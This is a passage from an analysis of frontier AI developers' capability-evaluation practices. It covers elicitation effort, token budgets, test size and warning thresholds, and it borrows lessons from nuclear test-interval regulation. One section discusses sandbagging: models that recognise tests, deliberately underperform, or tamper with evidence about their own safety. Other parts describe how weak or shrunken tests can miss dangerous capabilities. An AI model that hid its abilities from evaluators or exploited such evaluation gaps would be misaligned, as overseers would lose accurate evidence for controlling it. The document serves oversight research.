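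Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and some raised them more than using twenty times the compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people with far fewer resources than the developer could also use it.

A screener can use this unit to compare a cut in elicitation effort with a wider compute interval. The figures in months below assume that effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example.

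| Gain missing from the test | Equivalent number of fourfold intervals | Equivalent months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 5x | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 20x | 2.2 | 16.4 |

Leaving a technique worth 5x out of a test therefore hides more growth than Anthropic's old fourfold rule allowed between assessments, and uses up most of Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer. With such a test and assessments 4x apart, the warning comes between 1.2x short of the threshold and 3.3x past it.

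These conversions are rough. Davidson and colleagues reviewed gains on benchmarks, and the size of a gain depends on the task. Two techniques worth 5x each may overlap and together be worth much less than 25x. Developers have also made some techniques standard since 2023. Anthropic never adopted a unit of this kind. Its May 2025 policy counted improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation by calendar time, because Anthropic did not yet have a more precise measure of their effect.

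### How much a larger token budget reveals

The best recent measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times. The researchers raised the token budget well above the usual level, let the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of space, and let it submit new answers. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right.

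| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
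| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap because the model resubmits answers within its token budget, so a screener should not add them together. The gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

A larger token budget improved performance on the two software benchmarks only slightly, partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them improved by about 25% when the budget rose from one million tokens to ten million. Cutting a budget from 30 million tokens to 16 million might therefore be harmless, but cutting one from ten million to one million would not be.

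On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity, where larger budgets improved models' results on an offensive benchmark but not meaningfully on a defensive one. AISI thinks compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, a smaller token budget could badly weaken a cyber assessment but have little effect on a biology assessment made up of written questions. None of these studies tested help with biological weapons, so this is only a guess.

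Feedback also affects how well a model scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. Which condition is more realistic depends on the threat. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, whereas someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait weeks for a result.

### A year of progress in the token limit

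The effect is largest for hacking. For the most capable models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon AISI measured on cyber tasks from roughly two hours to 14. AISI measures these time horizons at an 80% success rate, rather than METR's 50%.

That sevenfold gain equals 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier found that models' cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months when it tested them with 2.5 million tokens. At that pace, models would take about 13 months to match the gain from the larger budget. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported for software tasks in November 2026, they would take about ten. A developer that cut its token budget from 50 million to 2.5 million would make its model look roughly a year less advanced, even if it tested just as often.

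The hours are approximate because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. But errors in those times would affect both budgets, so they cannot easily explain such a large difference.

A low token limit stops the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. In one of its tests, models attempt a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Long tasks like this are often the most similar to a real attack, so a low limit removes some of the most informative parts of the assessment.

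Newer models also make better use of large token budgets. Among models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps its token limit constant will therefore underestimate the ability of each new generation by more than the last, even if its framework and test stay the same.

Cost is a weak reason to set a low token limit on tests like these. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments AISI ran with Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' cyber abilities. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Week-long tasks would cost much more to run, and someone also has to build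 and maintain them.

AISI found diminishing returns from larger token budgets. Each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the warning level were 20%, the two-million-token test would miss this model however often the developer repeated it.

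Testers can look for the point where the score stops rising as the token budget grows. If it is still rising when the tokens run out, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI tested ten models on its hacking challenges, and all ten scores were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens.

When a small token budget is enough to solve nearly all of a suite's longest tasks, testers need harder tasks more than larger budgets. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached this point in AISI's narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. Lifting the limit would have pushed success rates too high to estimate a time horizon reliably.

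McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques and the same set-up for every benchmark, so their results do not show how much a specialist could add by adapting the tools to each task. Expert time is harder to measure than tokens and much harder to buy at short notice, and it may well be what developers are most tempted to cut.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

Giving a model more tokens and attempts helps only if the model uses them. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would widen the elicitation gap, and extra attempts might not narrow it.

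Sandbagging would also make the curve of score against budget misleading. A score that has stopped rising normally suggests that the budget was large enough, but a model deliberately failing could produce the same flat curve. Models may also get better at recognising tests as their other abilities improve, which would make assessments less reliable as models approached a threshold.

In its current policy, Anthropic says it expects to keep the risk from misaligned AI systems low but cannot make guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also recommends, as non-binding guidance for the industry, that developers of AI systems that can automate research consider whether those systems have tampered with much of the key evidence about their own safety.

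OpenAI's 2025 framework gives two possible responses to sandbagging. OpenAI could find a way to draw out the ability despite the sandbagging, perhaps by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks or making the test look more like ordinary work. Alternatively, it could assume a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

The second requires an estimate of how much ability the model is hiding. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hacking test but 35% on equally hard problems that staff give it in their normal work. OpenAI could add the 15-point difference, plus a further margin, to the model's scores on other tests. The estimate would be too low if the model also underperformed for the staff.

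OpenAI calls these "potential" responses and lists sandbagging as a research category, an area it studies and reviews periodically. Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure abilities in the research categories. OpenAI's promise to publish evaluation results covers only its main risk categories. A screener would therefore need to ask whether OpenAI tested a particular model for sandbagging and what allowance it made.

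Some elicitation techniques are more valuable than their effect on an ordinary benchmark suggests, because a model may be sandbagging. Fine-tuning may add little to the score of a model that is already showing its full ability, but a lot to the score of one that is deliberately underperforming. If a revision drops fine-tuning because it no longer improves results, the screener should ask whether the developer has another way to check for sandbagging.

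### Known shortfalls at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reported in its October 2024 review that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N (giving a model several attempts and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having it reason step by step before answering). Anthropic said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and that it had begun tracking such gaps systematically.

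An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy later gave a different account, writing that the under-elicitation had been significant but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably would not have pushed them over.

The company's statement implies that the scores were roughly right, while the employee's implies that they were too low but the conclusion was still correct. The employee could well be right. If a dangerous model would score 50% and the tested model scored 5%, even tripling the score would not change the conclusion. But testers judge the distance to a threshold partly from the scores that poor elicitation has lowered, so they need an independent reason to believe the distance is large. Anthropic described the gaps in an internal report, so outsiders cannot check how large they were.

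This defence also gets weaker as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. When a model is close to a threshold, testing it without a basic technique could change the verdict.

OpenAI's shortfall is more disputed. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test the "worst known case", which it said would include versions of the model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Stein-Perlman alleged that OpenAI had "ignored the 'fine-tuned' part". The allegation appears in a footnote without examples, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's admission.

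The 2025 framework no longer includes this general promise. It mentions fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. OpenAI's change log describes the revision as providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach". That is accurate, since the new text also calls for the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, but the log doesn't mention the dropped promise or the twofold rule.

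If Stein-Perlman is right, the revision probably changed few of the tests OpenAI ran. But it removed a commitment that critics or employees could have used to demand better tests. The new condition also doesn't account for theft, since a thief could fine-tune a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic dealt with this in its 2025 policy by telling its testers to assume that theft was possible.

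Stein-Perlman also wrote that OpenAI had rushed earlier evaluations to finish them before deployment without delaying the release. The suggested remedy was a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation. If rushed work typically lowers scores by 15 points, a developer could add 15 points to the result and treat the model as if it had earned the higher score.

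OpenAI agrees that any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's ability, and says it accounts for this uncertainty in its assessments. But it does not say how much further ability it allows for beyond what it measured. To clear a model, a developer needs some idea of the most the model can do, which a lower bound alone does not give.

OpenAI also reserves expert testing for some models. After a model's automated evaluations, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluation. If the automated scores are low, the group may decide that no further work is necessary. So if the automated tests fail to draw out a model's full ability, the experts who could have found it may never test the model. OpenAI says it will use periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, which would help catch such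 failures if some of the models chosen had scored low.

### What the wording lets a screener check

| Type of promise | Example | What a screener can check |
|---|---|---|
| An amount | Anthropic, 2023: 1% of compute for elicitation | Whether the developer spent it |
| A named technique | OpenAI, 2023: versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Whether the developer used it |
| A standard | Anthropic, 2025: the resources of a realistic attacker | Whether the developer described such an attacker and matched those resources |
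| General effort | Anthropic, 2026: "significant effort" | Very little |

Commitments to a set amount of effort or to named techniques are the easiest to verify, but they can become outdated. Anthropic gave this reasonable explanation for dropping the 1% figure in 2024. A list of techniques written in 2023 would probably not have called for 50 million tokens per attempt, and a team can spend a fixed amount of compute on the wrong things.

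If a standard requires testers to match the effort an attacker could make, it rises as attackers get better tools, without anyone having to revise the framework. The difficulty is deciding which attacker to assume. Anthropic's 2025 policy considers techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", but not ones that need confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to the adversary in its threat model, so a screener would need to check how much skill, money and time that adversary has.

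Anthropic's 2025 policy combined a standard with a minimum. Testers had to use models without safety training and do at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and fewer refusals. They also had to check that a low score reflected the model's limits rather than a fault in the test. This seems the best wording, because a screener can verify the minimum while the standard keeps rising above it.

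The current version, 3.4, drops both from its requirements for Risk Reports. Anthropic promises instead to put "significant effort into investigating" the case that its models are risky, and to publish what it finds. Google's promise to "seek to apply" appropriate tools and computing time is similarly loose. Either company may do as much elicitation as before, or more, but if it did much less, a screener would struggle to show that it had broken the framework.

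When the wording is this loose, a screener has to look at the assessments themselves. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, warns that a hacking score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". The screener should ask which version of the model the developer tested, what tools it had, how many attempts it made, how many tokens it could use per attempt, and whether the score was still rising at the limit. Comparing the answers with those for the previous model would reveal a cut in effort that isn't visible in the framework's text.

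Dropping a named technique is harmless if it has become obsolete. For example, a rule that testers must ask for step-by-step reasoning adds little once models reason that way by default. Replacing a technique with a stronger one is also harmless. A revision might replace ten short attempts with a long run that allows several submissions. Dropping a technique on the grounds that no attacker could use it is riskier, since an attacker who steals the weights can use almost any technique.

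A developer can support a claim that a technique is obsolete by running the same test on its newest model with and without it. The test should use tasks that the model sometimes solves, because no technique will make a visible difference on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. If the scores match and the developer has another way to check for sandbagging, the screener can accept the change. If the developer has not made the comparison, the screener can use the technique's last measured gain to estimate how much the new test will miss.

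## How many tests are run, and what result counts as a warning

Even if testers draw out everything a model can do, they see its performance only on the tasks they chose. A model that can solve 60% of hacking problems in general may solve only four of the ten in the test, and would go undetected if the warning level were five. The test's sensitivity therefore depends on the number of tasks and the score that counts as a warning, and a revision can change either by altering a few words.

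### Forty tasks or ten

Consider two models. One has crossed the threshold and solves each task with probability 0.6. The other is short of it and solves each task with probability 0.4. The developer raises a warning if a model solves at least half the tasks. If the result on one task has no bearing on the result on another, the probability of solving exactly j tasks out of n is:

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

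Here p is the probability of solving one task, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks from n. Summing the formula over every j that reaches the warning level gives the probability of a warning. The table also shows a slightly stricter rule, under which the model must solve more than half the tasks.

| Tasks | At least half: dangerous model flagged | At least half: harmless model flagged | More than half: dangerous model flagged | More than half: harmless model flagged |
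|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 37% | 63% | 17% |
| 20 | 87% | 24% | 76% | 13% |
| 40 | 93% | 13% | 87% | 7% |
| 100 | 98% | 3% | 97% | 2% |

With 40 tasks, the warning comes 93% of the time when it should and 13% of the time when it should not. With 10 tasks, those rates are 83% and 37%.

Cutting the test to ten tasks is worse than the ten-point drop in sensitivity suggests, because few developers would accept false alarms on more than a third of their harmless models. They would probably raise the warning level. Requiring six tasks out of ten lowers false alarms to 17%, close to the rate for the 40-task test, but the test then catches only 63% of dangerous models. On a ten-task test, changing "at least half" to "more than half" therefore lowers sensitivity by 20 percentage points, even though it could look like a minor wording edit.

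False alarms also make real warnings easier to dismiss. If one in 20 of the models a developer tests has crossed the threshold, about 27% of the warnings from the 40-task test are real, compared with 11% from the ten-task test. Staff who have dealt with eight or nine false alarms in a row may not investigate the next warning carefully.

The rule for scoring repeated attempts matters just as much. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task and gets five independent attempts. It has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 16% chance of succeeding in most of them. If a developer used to count one success as a warning and now requires success in most attempts, the test becomes much less sensitive even though the tasks are the same. The stricter rule suits a threat in which the attacker gets one chance, but many attackers can try again.

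### Why 40 attempts may not be worth 40 tasks

These figures assume that each result is independent, but real results are not always so. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which were near the limit of GPT-5's ability. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

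The table still holds if the developer picks tasks at random from a large pool and the model attempts each one once, but not if the developer counts repeated attempts as extra tasks. Suppose the model always solves the easiest third of tasks, never solves the hardest third, and solves the rest half the time. Then 40 attempts spread evenly over ten tasks reveal about as much about its overall success rate as 13 tasks attempted once each. Even unlimited attempts at those ten tasks would reveal only as much as 15 tasks attempted once each. In this example, a revision that replaces 40 tasks attempted once with ten tasks attempted four times keeps the number of runs but loses about two-thirds of the evidence. Near-duplicate tasks cause the same problem.

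Adding tasks also cannot remove an error that all the tasks share. METR's time horizons, for example, rest on estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of eight hours could mean anything from 3.5 to 18 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the choice of whether to include them could decide whether a model reached a warning level.

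The choice of statistical model also matters. Fithian relaxed METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, and the resulting estimates were better at predicting results left out of the fit. Fithian suggests interpreting time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that show whether the measure is working. A screener's simplest request is an error range for the score and a statement of whether the warning level applies to the score or to the top of the range. If a model solves 20 of 40 tasks, for example, the range for its true success rate is about 35% to 65%.

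### A cheap test that decides whether to run a thorough one

Thorough tests can require experts, outside evaluators or laboratory studies, so developers often run a cheap test first. If the cheap test flags 85% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and five of every 100 models are dangerous, the developer needs to run the thorough test on only about 23 of every 100 models.

This saving reduces sensitivity, because a dangerous model now has to trip both tests. If the cheap test has a sensitivity of 0.85, the thorough one has 0.90, and they miss independently, the combined sensitivity is:

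0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765

So the developer catches about 77% of dangerous models. The figure is higher if the two tests tend to miss the same models, because the thorough test would have missed some of those models anyway. But it can't exceed 85%, however good the thorough test becomes.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI adopted arrangements of this kind.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) |
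|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | Preliminary assessment | Scalable evaluations, which are automated |
| What it is meant to show | Whether the model is notably more capable than the last one fully assessed | Whether the model may have reached a threshold |
| What leads to the thorough test | A fourfold rise in effective compute, six months of accumulated techniques, or a decision by the Responsible Scaling Officer | A request from the Safety Advisory Group |
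| How the developer checks the cheap test | No procedure given | Periodic deep dives |
| When the thorough test is due at the latest | At the first preliminary assessment after six months | No date set |

The six-month condition in Anthropic's version 2 limits the damage from a poor preliminary assessment. After six months, a model needs the comprehensive assessment whatever its preliminary scores, so the combined sensitivity returns to that of the comprehensive one. Before then, a dangerous skill could grow without the model's average score showing a fourfold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic would see no need for the comprehensive assessment. The company called effective compute "an open research question" and described no way of checking whether the preliminary assessment had missed models that the comprehensive one would have caught. It said the comprehensive testing and the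 decision should ideally finish within about a month.

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI aims for "high precision and high recall", meaning most warnings should be real and the tests should catch most dangerous models. The framework contains no target for either.

OpenAI's deep dives can reveal misses only if they include low-scoring models, just as the bowel cancer study could measure misses only because patients with negative tests also had the examination. OpenAI would also need to run quite a lot of them. If ten deep dives on low-scoring models found nothing, up to about a quarter of such models could still be dangerous, at the usual 95% confidence level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman understands deep dives to be the less frequent of the two kinds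 of test, and OpenAI does not say how often it runs them.

### When frequent cheap tests make up for the loss

OpenAI defends automated tests by arguing that they can keep up with faster model improvement. This is a good argument as long as the tests' misses are random.

One developer might run the thorough test on every model every six months, while another runs the cheap test every two months and, if that gives a warning, immediately runs the thorough test. With the sensitivities above and independent misses, the mean delay before detection is 3.7 months on the first schedule and 1.6 months on the second. The second schedule has the shorter mean delay as long as its rounds are no more than about four and a half months apart.

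The cheap test might consistently miss the same kinds of capability. For example, a test made up of written biology questions might not detect a model's skill at guiding laboratory work.

| Schedule | Detected within 6 months if the cheap test's misses are random | Detected within 6 months if they are systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough test every 6 months | 90% | 90% |
| Cheap test every 2 months, thorough test only if it is tripped | 99% | 85% |
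| The same, plus a thorough test every 6 months regardless | 99% | 98% |

If the thorough test misses at random, as assumed in the table, frequent simpler tests make up for being less thorough within six months, provided that fewer than about two-thirds of their misses are systematic. A developer that doesn't know this share can avoid relying on it by running the thorough test at fixed intervals, whatever the simpler tests show. That removes some of the saving, but far less than running the thorough test every time would.

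A revision that adds a less thorough screening test may improve detection, worsen it, or do little, and the frequency of screening alone doesn't settle which. The most useful clause to look for is a deadline for the thorough test that applies even if every screening result is reassuring. Removing such a deadline from an existing framework weakens it unless another trigger, such as a compulsory thorough test before each release, serves the same purpose.

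### Tests that become too easy

A test also becomes less sensitive as models improve, even if the developer doesn't change it. Researchers call a test saturated when nearly every new model solves nearly every task. Scores then cluster near the top and no longer separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Only the difficulty of the tasks changes between rows of the next table. In each row, the test has 40 tasks and the dangerous model's odds of solving a task are 2.25 times the harmless model's, so the gap in ability is the same.

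| Harmless model solves | Dangerous model solves | Tasks solved for a warning | Dangerous model flagged | Harmless model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 20 | 93% | 13% |
| 90% | 95.3% | 38 | 71% | 22% |
| 97.5% | 98.9% | 40 | 64% | 36% |

In the last row, the test is not much better than tossing a coin. A developer could make up for easy tasks by using more of them, but would need nearly four times as many in the middle row and about 15 times as many in the last.

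A test suite can become saturated quickly. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person over eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This narrowed the error ranges, but the suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. A month later, the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

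Claude Opus 4.6, released around then, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November. Cotra attributes the wide interval to the task suite being nearly saturated, and adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take on them. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

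Kinniment and colleagues responded in November with harder tasks, on which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The title of their update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

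Tasks like these leave models plenty of room to improve, but people have to score some of them, which makes large tests expensive and samples small again. A task that every model fails is also no better for telling models apart than one that every model passes. METR will learn more from the evaluation-design task once some models succeed at it.

How much saturation matters depends on the test's role. If every model reaches the warning level on a quick test, the developer has to run the thorough test every time, which takes more work but doesn't make it miss more dangerous capabilities. The risk is that the developer then raises the warning level to save work. If the developer was using the easy test to rule out a dangerous capability, saturation removes that evidence. Anthropic's version 2 allowed it to rule out its AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range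 of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that fails those tasks almost certainly can't do a researcher's job, but one that passes them may or may not be able to. Anthropic planned for this by promising to begin testing for the full threshold once a model reached that level.

### When the result is unclear

When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer can apply the stronger protections unless the tests rule out a crossing, or it can wait until it determines that a crossing has happened. The tests are the same under both rules, but inconclusive results count as a warning only under the first, which makes the first rule more sensitive.

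Under the rule "protect unless ruled out", the developer withholds protection only if the model scores so low that a dangerous model would score that low at most 5% of the time. Under "protect once shown", the developer adds protection only if the model scores so high that a harmless model would score that high at most 5% of the time.

| Tasks | Rule | Dangerous model gets protection | Harmless model gets protection |
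|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Protect unless ruled out | 96% | 21% |
| 40 | Protect once shown | 79% | 4% |
| 10 | Protect unless ruled out | 99% | 83% |
| 10 | Protect once shown | 17% | 1% |

On a ten-task test, sensitivity can be as low as 17% or as high as 99%, depending on the rule for unclear results. The rule also affects the developer's incentive to test well. A developer that must rule out danger ends up with unnecessary protections when its test is small, so it has a reason to test better, whereas one that acts only on proof of danger can release more models by testing less. A screener who sees a cut in the number of tasks should therefore check the rule for unclear results before deciding how much the cut matters.

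Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as protecting a harmless model, the developer should add protection whenever the chance of a crossing is above about 5%. For a weapon that could kill thousands, 20 may be far too small a ratio. But a false alarm is also much worse if the protection is a halt to development.

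Anthropic's version 2 adopted the precautionary rule. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold, upgrade to a set of protections called ASL-3, and test whether the model needed the next level up. Anthropic expected there might be a substantial period when it could not rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. For a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 protections were in place.

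In May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary, saying it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. If the rule had required proof, Opus 4 could have launched with the weaker protections while testing continued. Nobody has shown that the model had crossed the threshold, so the protections may have been a false alarm, but the rule allows some false alarms in order to reduce misses.

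OpenAI's wording leans the other way. The Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. When OpenAI first used version 2, in April 2025, the group determined that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any category. OpenAI does not say how the group should decide if the deep dive is also inconclusive. It does promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination, and to require extra protections for models it forecasts will reach Critical. These promises cover some unclear cases, but not a model that has a real chance of being dangerous but does not yet appear likely to be.

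OpenAI can be more cautious than its framework's wording requires, as when it paused some work on Astra based only on preliminary evidence. A later team with a tighter release date could follow the same framework and wait for stronger evidence before pausing.

One weakness of the precautionary rule is that the developer also decides what counts as ruling out a danger. When Anthropic had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as over it. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had become harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but it still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not.

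If Anthropic had formally found that Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, it would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. It published a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 anyway, having promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the practical difference may have been small. But a developer can stop publishing voluntary reports, whereas a formal finding would have bound Anthropic for as long as the policy stayed the same.

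More evidence doesn't always resolve the doubt, and the acceleration of AI research is an example. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them. Mowshowitz reports a plausible range of 1.3 to three times the earlier pace, which includes the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, although METR was not measuring exactly the same thing. A developer that had to rule out a doubling could not do so with that range, but a developer that waited for proof of a doubling could carry on.

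## How nuclear regulators and cervical screening programmes justify longer test intervals

Anthropic argued in 2024 that testing less often would let it test better, but outsiders could not check this without knowing how good the tests were. Nuclear plants and cervical screening programmes also lengthen the intervals between tests, often for similar reasons, since testing costs money, takes staff time and can do some harm. But they have to produce evidence first, so someone screening a framework revision can compare the developer's explanation with the evidence those fields require.

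### Why engineers test equipment that is standing idle

A nuclear plant has pumps, valves and diesel generators that do nothing until there is an emergency. If one breaks while idle, nobody knows until somebody tests it or the plant needs it.

Suppose a pump fails at a rate of λ per year and engineers test it every T years. If failures are rare, the chance of a failure between two tests is about λT, and a pump that fails stays broken for half the interval on average. The share of time for which the pump would not work, its unavailability, is therefore about:

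λT/2

A pump with one hidden failure every ten years has a failure rate (λ) of 0.1 per year. It is unavailable 1.25% of the time, or between four and five days a year, if tested every three months, and 2.5% of the time, or about nine days a year, if tested every six months. The formula multiplies the failure rate by half the test interval (T/2), which is the mean detection delay for a perfect test. Using it therefore requires a failure rate, which AI developers don't have.

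Plants often install two pumps where one would be enough. If the pumps fail independently, doubling the test interval quadruples the chance that both are broken at once. Testing both pumps together, rather than spacing their tests evenly, also raises that chance by 60%, even though each pump is tested just as often. With the pump above and six-month intervals, it rises from 0.052% to 0.083%. An AI developer could lose coverage in a similar way if its calendar assessments came to fall in the same week as its release assessments.

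### How a US plant lengthens a test interval

The technical specifications in a US nuclear plant's licence set its operating limits and list its compulsory tests. Changing them normally takes a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (NEI 04-10, 2007), the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, set out a method that lets plants control most of their test frequencies themselves. The method moves the frequencies out of the licence but leaves the tests in it, so a plant cannot use this route to weaken a test while also running it less often.

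The NRC approved the method, but it does not cover tests triggered by an event or by the condition of the equipment, or tests whose frequency another programme already controls. If AI frameworks had a similar arrangement, a developer could lengthen a six-month interval between tests but could not drop a test required before each release.

A plant usually proposes the next interval up, such as quarterly instead of monthly. It checks whether it promised the NRC to keep the old interval for some other reason. If it has already lengthened the interval under the programme, it needs three successful tests in a row before doing so again, or two if the current interval is longer than six months.

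Next, the plant calculates the added risk. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. A related measure is the expected number per year of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early.

| Added risk per year | Limit for one change | Limit for all changes together |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
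| Large early release | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

To use the limits in the last column, the plant must also show that its total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

Suppose an emergency that needs the pump happens once in 1,000 years, and that when the pump fails, the other safeguards also fail one time in 20. Moving from three-month to six-month tests raises the pump's unavailability by 0.0125, so the added core damage frequency is:

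0.001 × 0.0125 × 0.05 = 0.000000625

That is about 0.6 in a million, which is within the limit. Moving straight to yearly tests would add 1.9 in a million, which exceeds the limit.

Failure rates are uncertain, so NEI also has the plant repeat the calculation with a rate three times as high. At that rate, the six-month interval adds 1.9 in a million too. The plant may still adopt the interval if the original estimate is within the limit and it can give other reasons for confidence, such as long experience with the same type of pump at other sites.

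The method is stricter about missing data. Some pumps fail because of the strain of starting up, and a longer test interval does not add to those failures. If a plant does not know what share of its failures have this cause, it must assume that none do, which gives the highest estimate of the risk from a longer interval.

The NRC considers more than calculated risk when it judges a longer test interval. Its Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers changes to test frequencies and refers to Regulatory Guide 1.174 for how much added risk is acceptable. The criteria in the current version of the second guide, *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, also include whether a change preserves a reasonable balance among the plant's layers of defence. Risk calculations may support that judgement but should not be its only basis, because they can leave out kinds of failure that nobody has foreseen.

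A panel then approves the new interval, rejects it or phases it in. Its members are the plant's own managers and specialists, including a risk engineer and someone with experience of the tests, so it is not fully independent. But the panel has to apply limits it did not choose, and the plant keeps records that the NRC can audit.

After the interval is extended, the plant monitors how the equipment performs. If a test at the new interval gives a poor result, staff must assess whether the longer wait contributed, and if it did, the panel restores the old interval. Evidence that the longer interval is safe builds up slowly, partly because there are fewer tests, and NEI warns that statistically meaningful data can take several years to collect. The failure rate may also change with the interval, and *A Bayesian Method for Estimating Potential Impact of Increase in STI* (Cofre-Martel, Rochon and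 colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate by how much.

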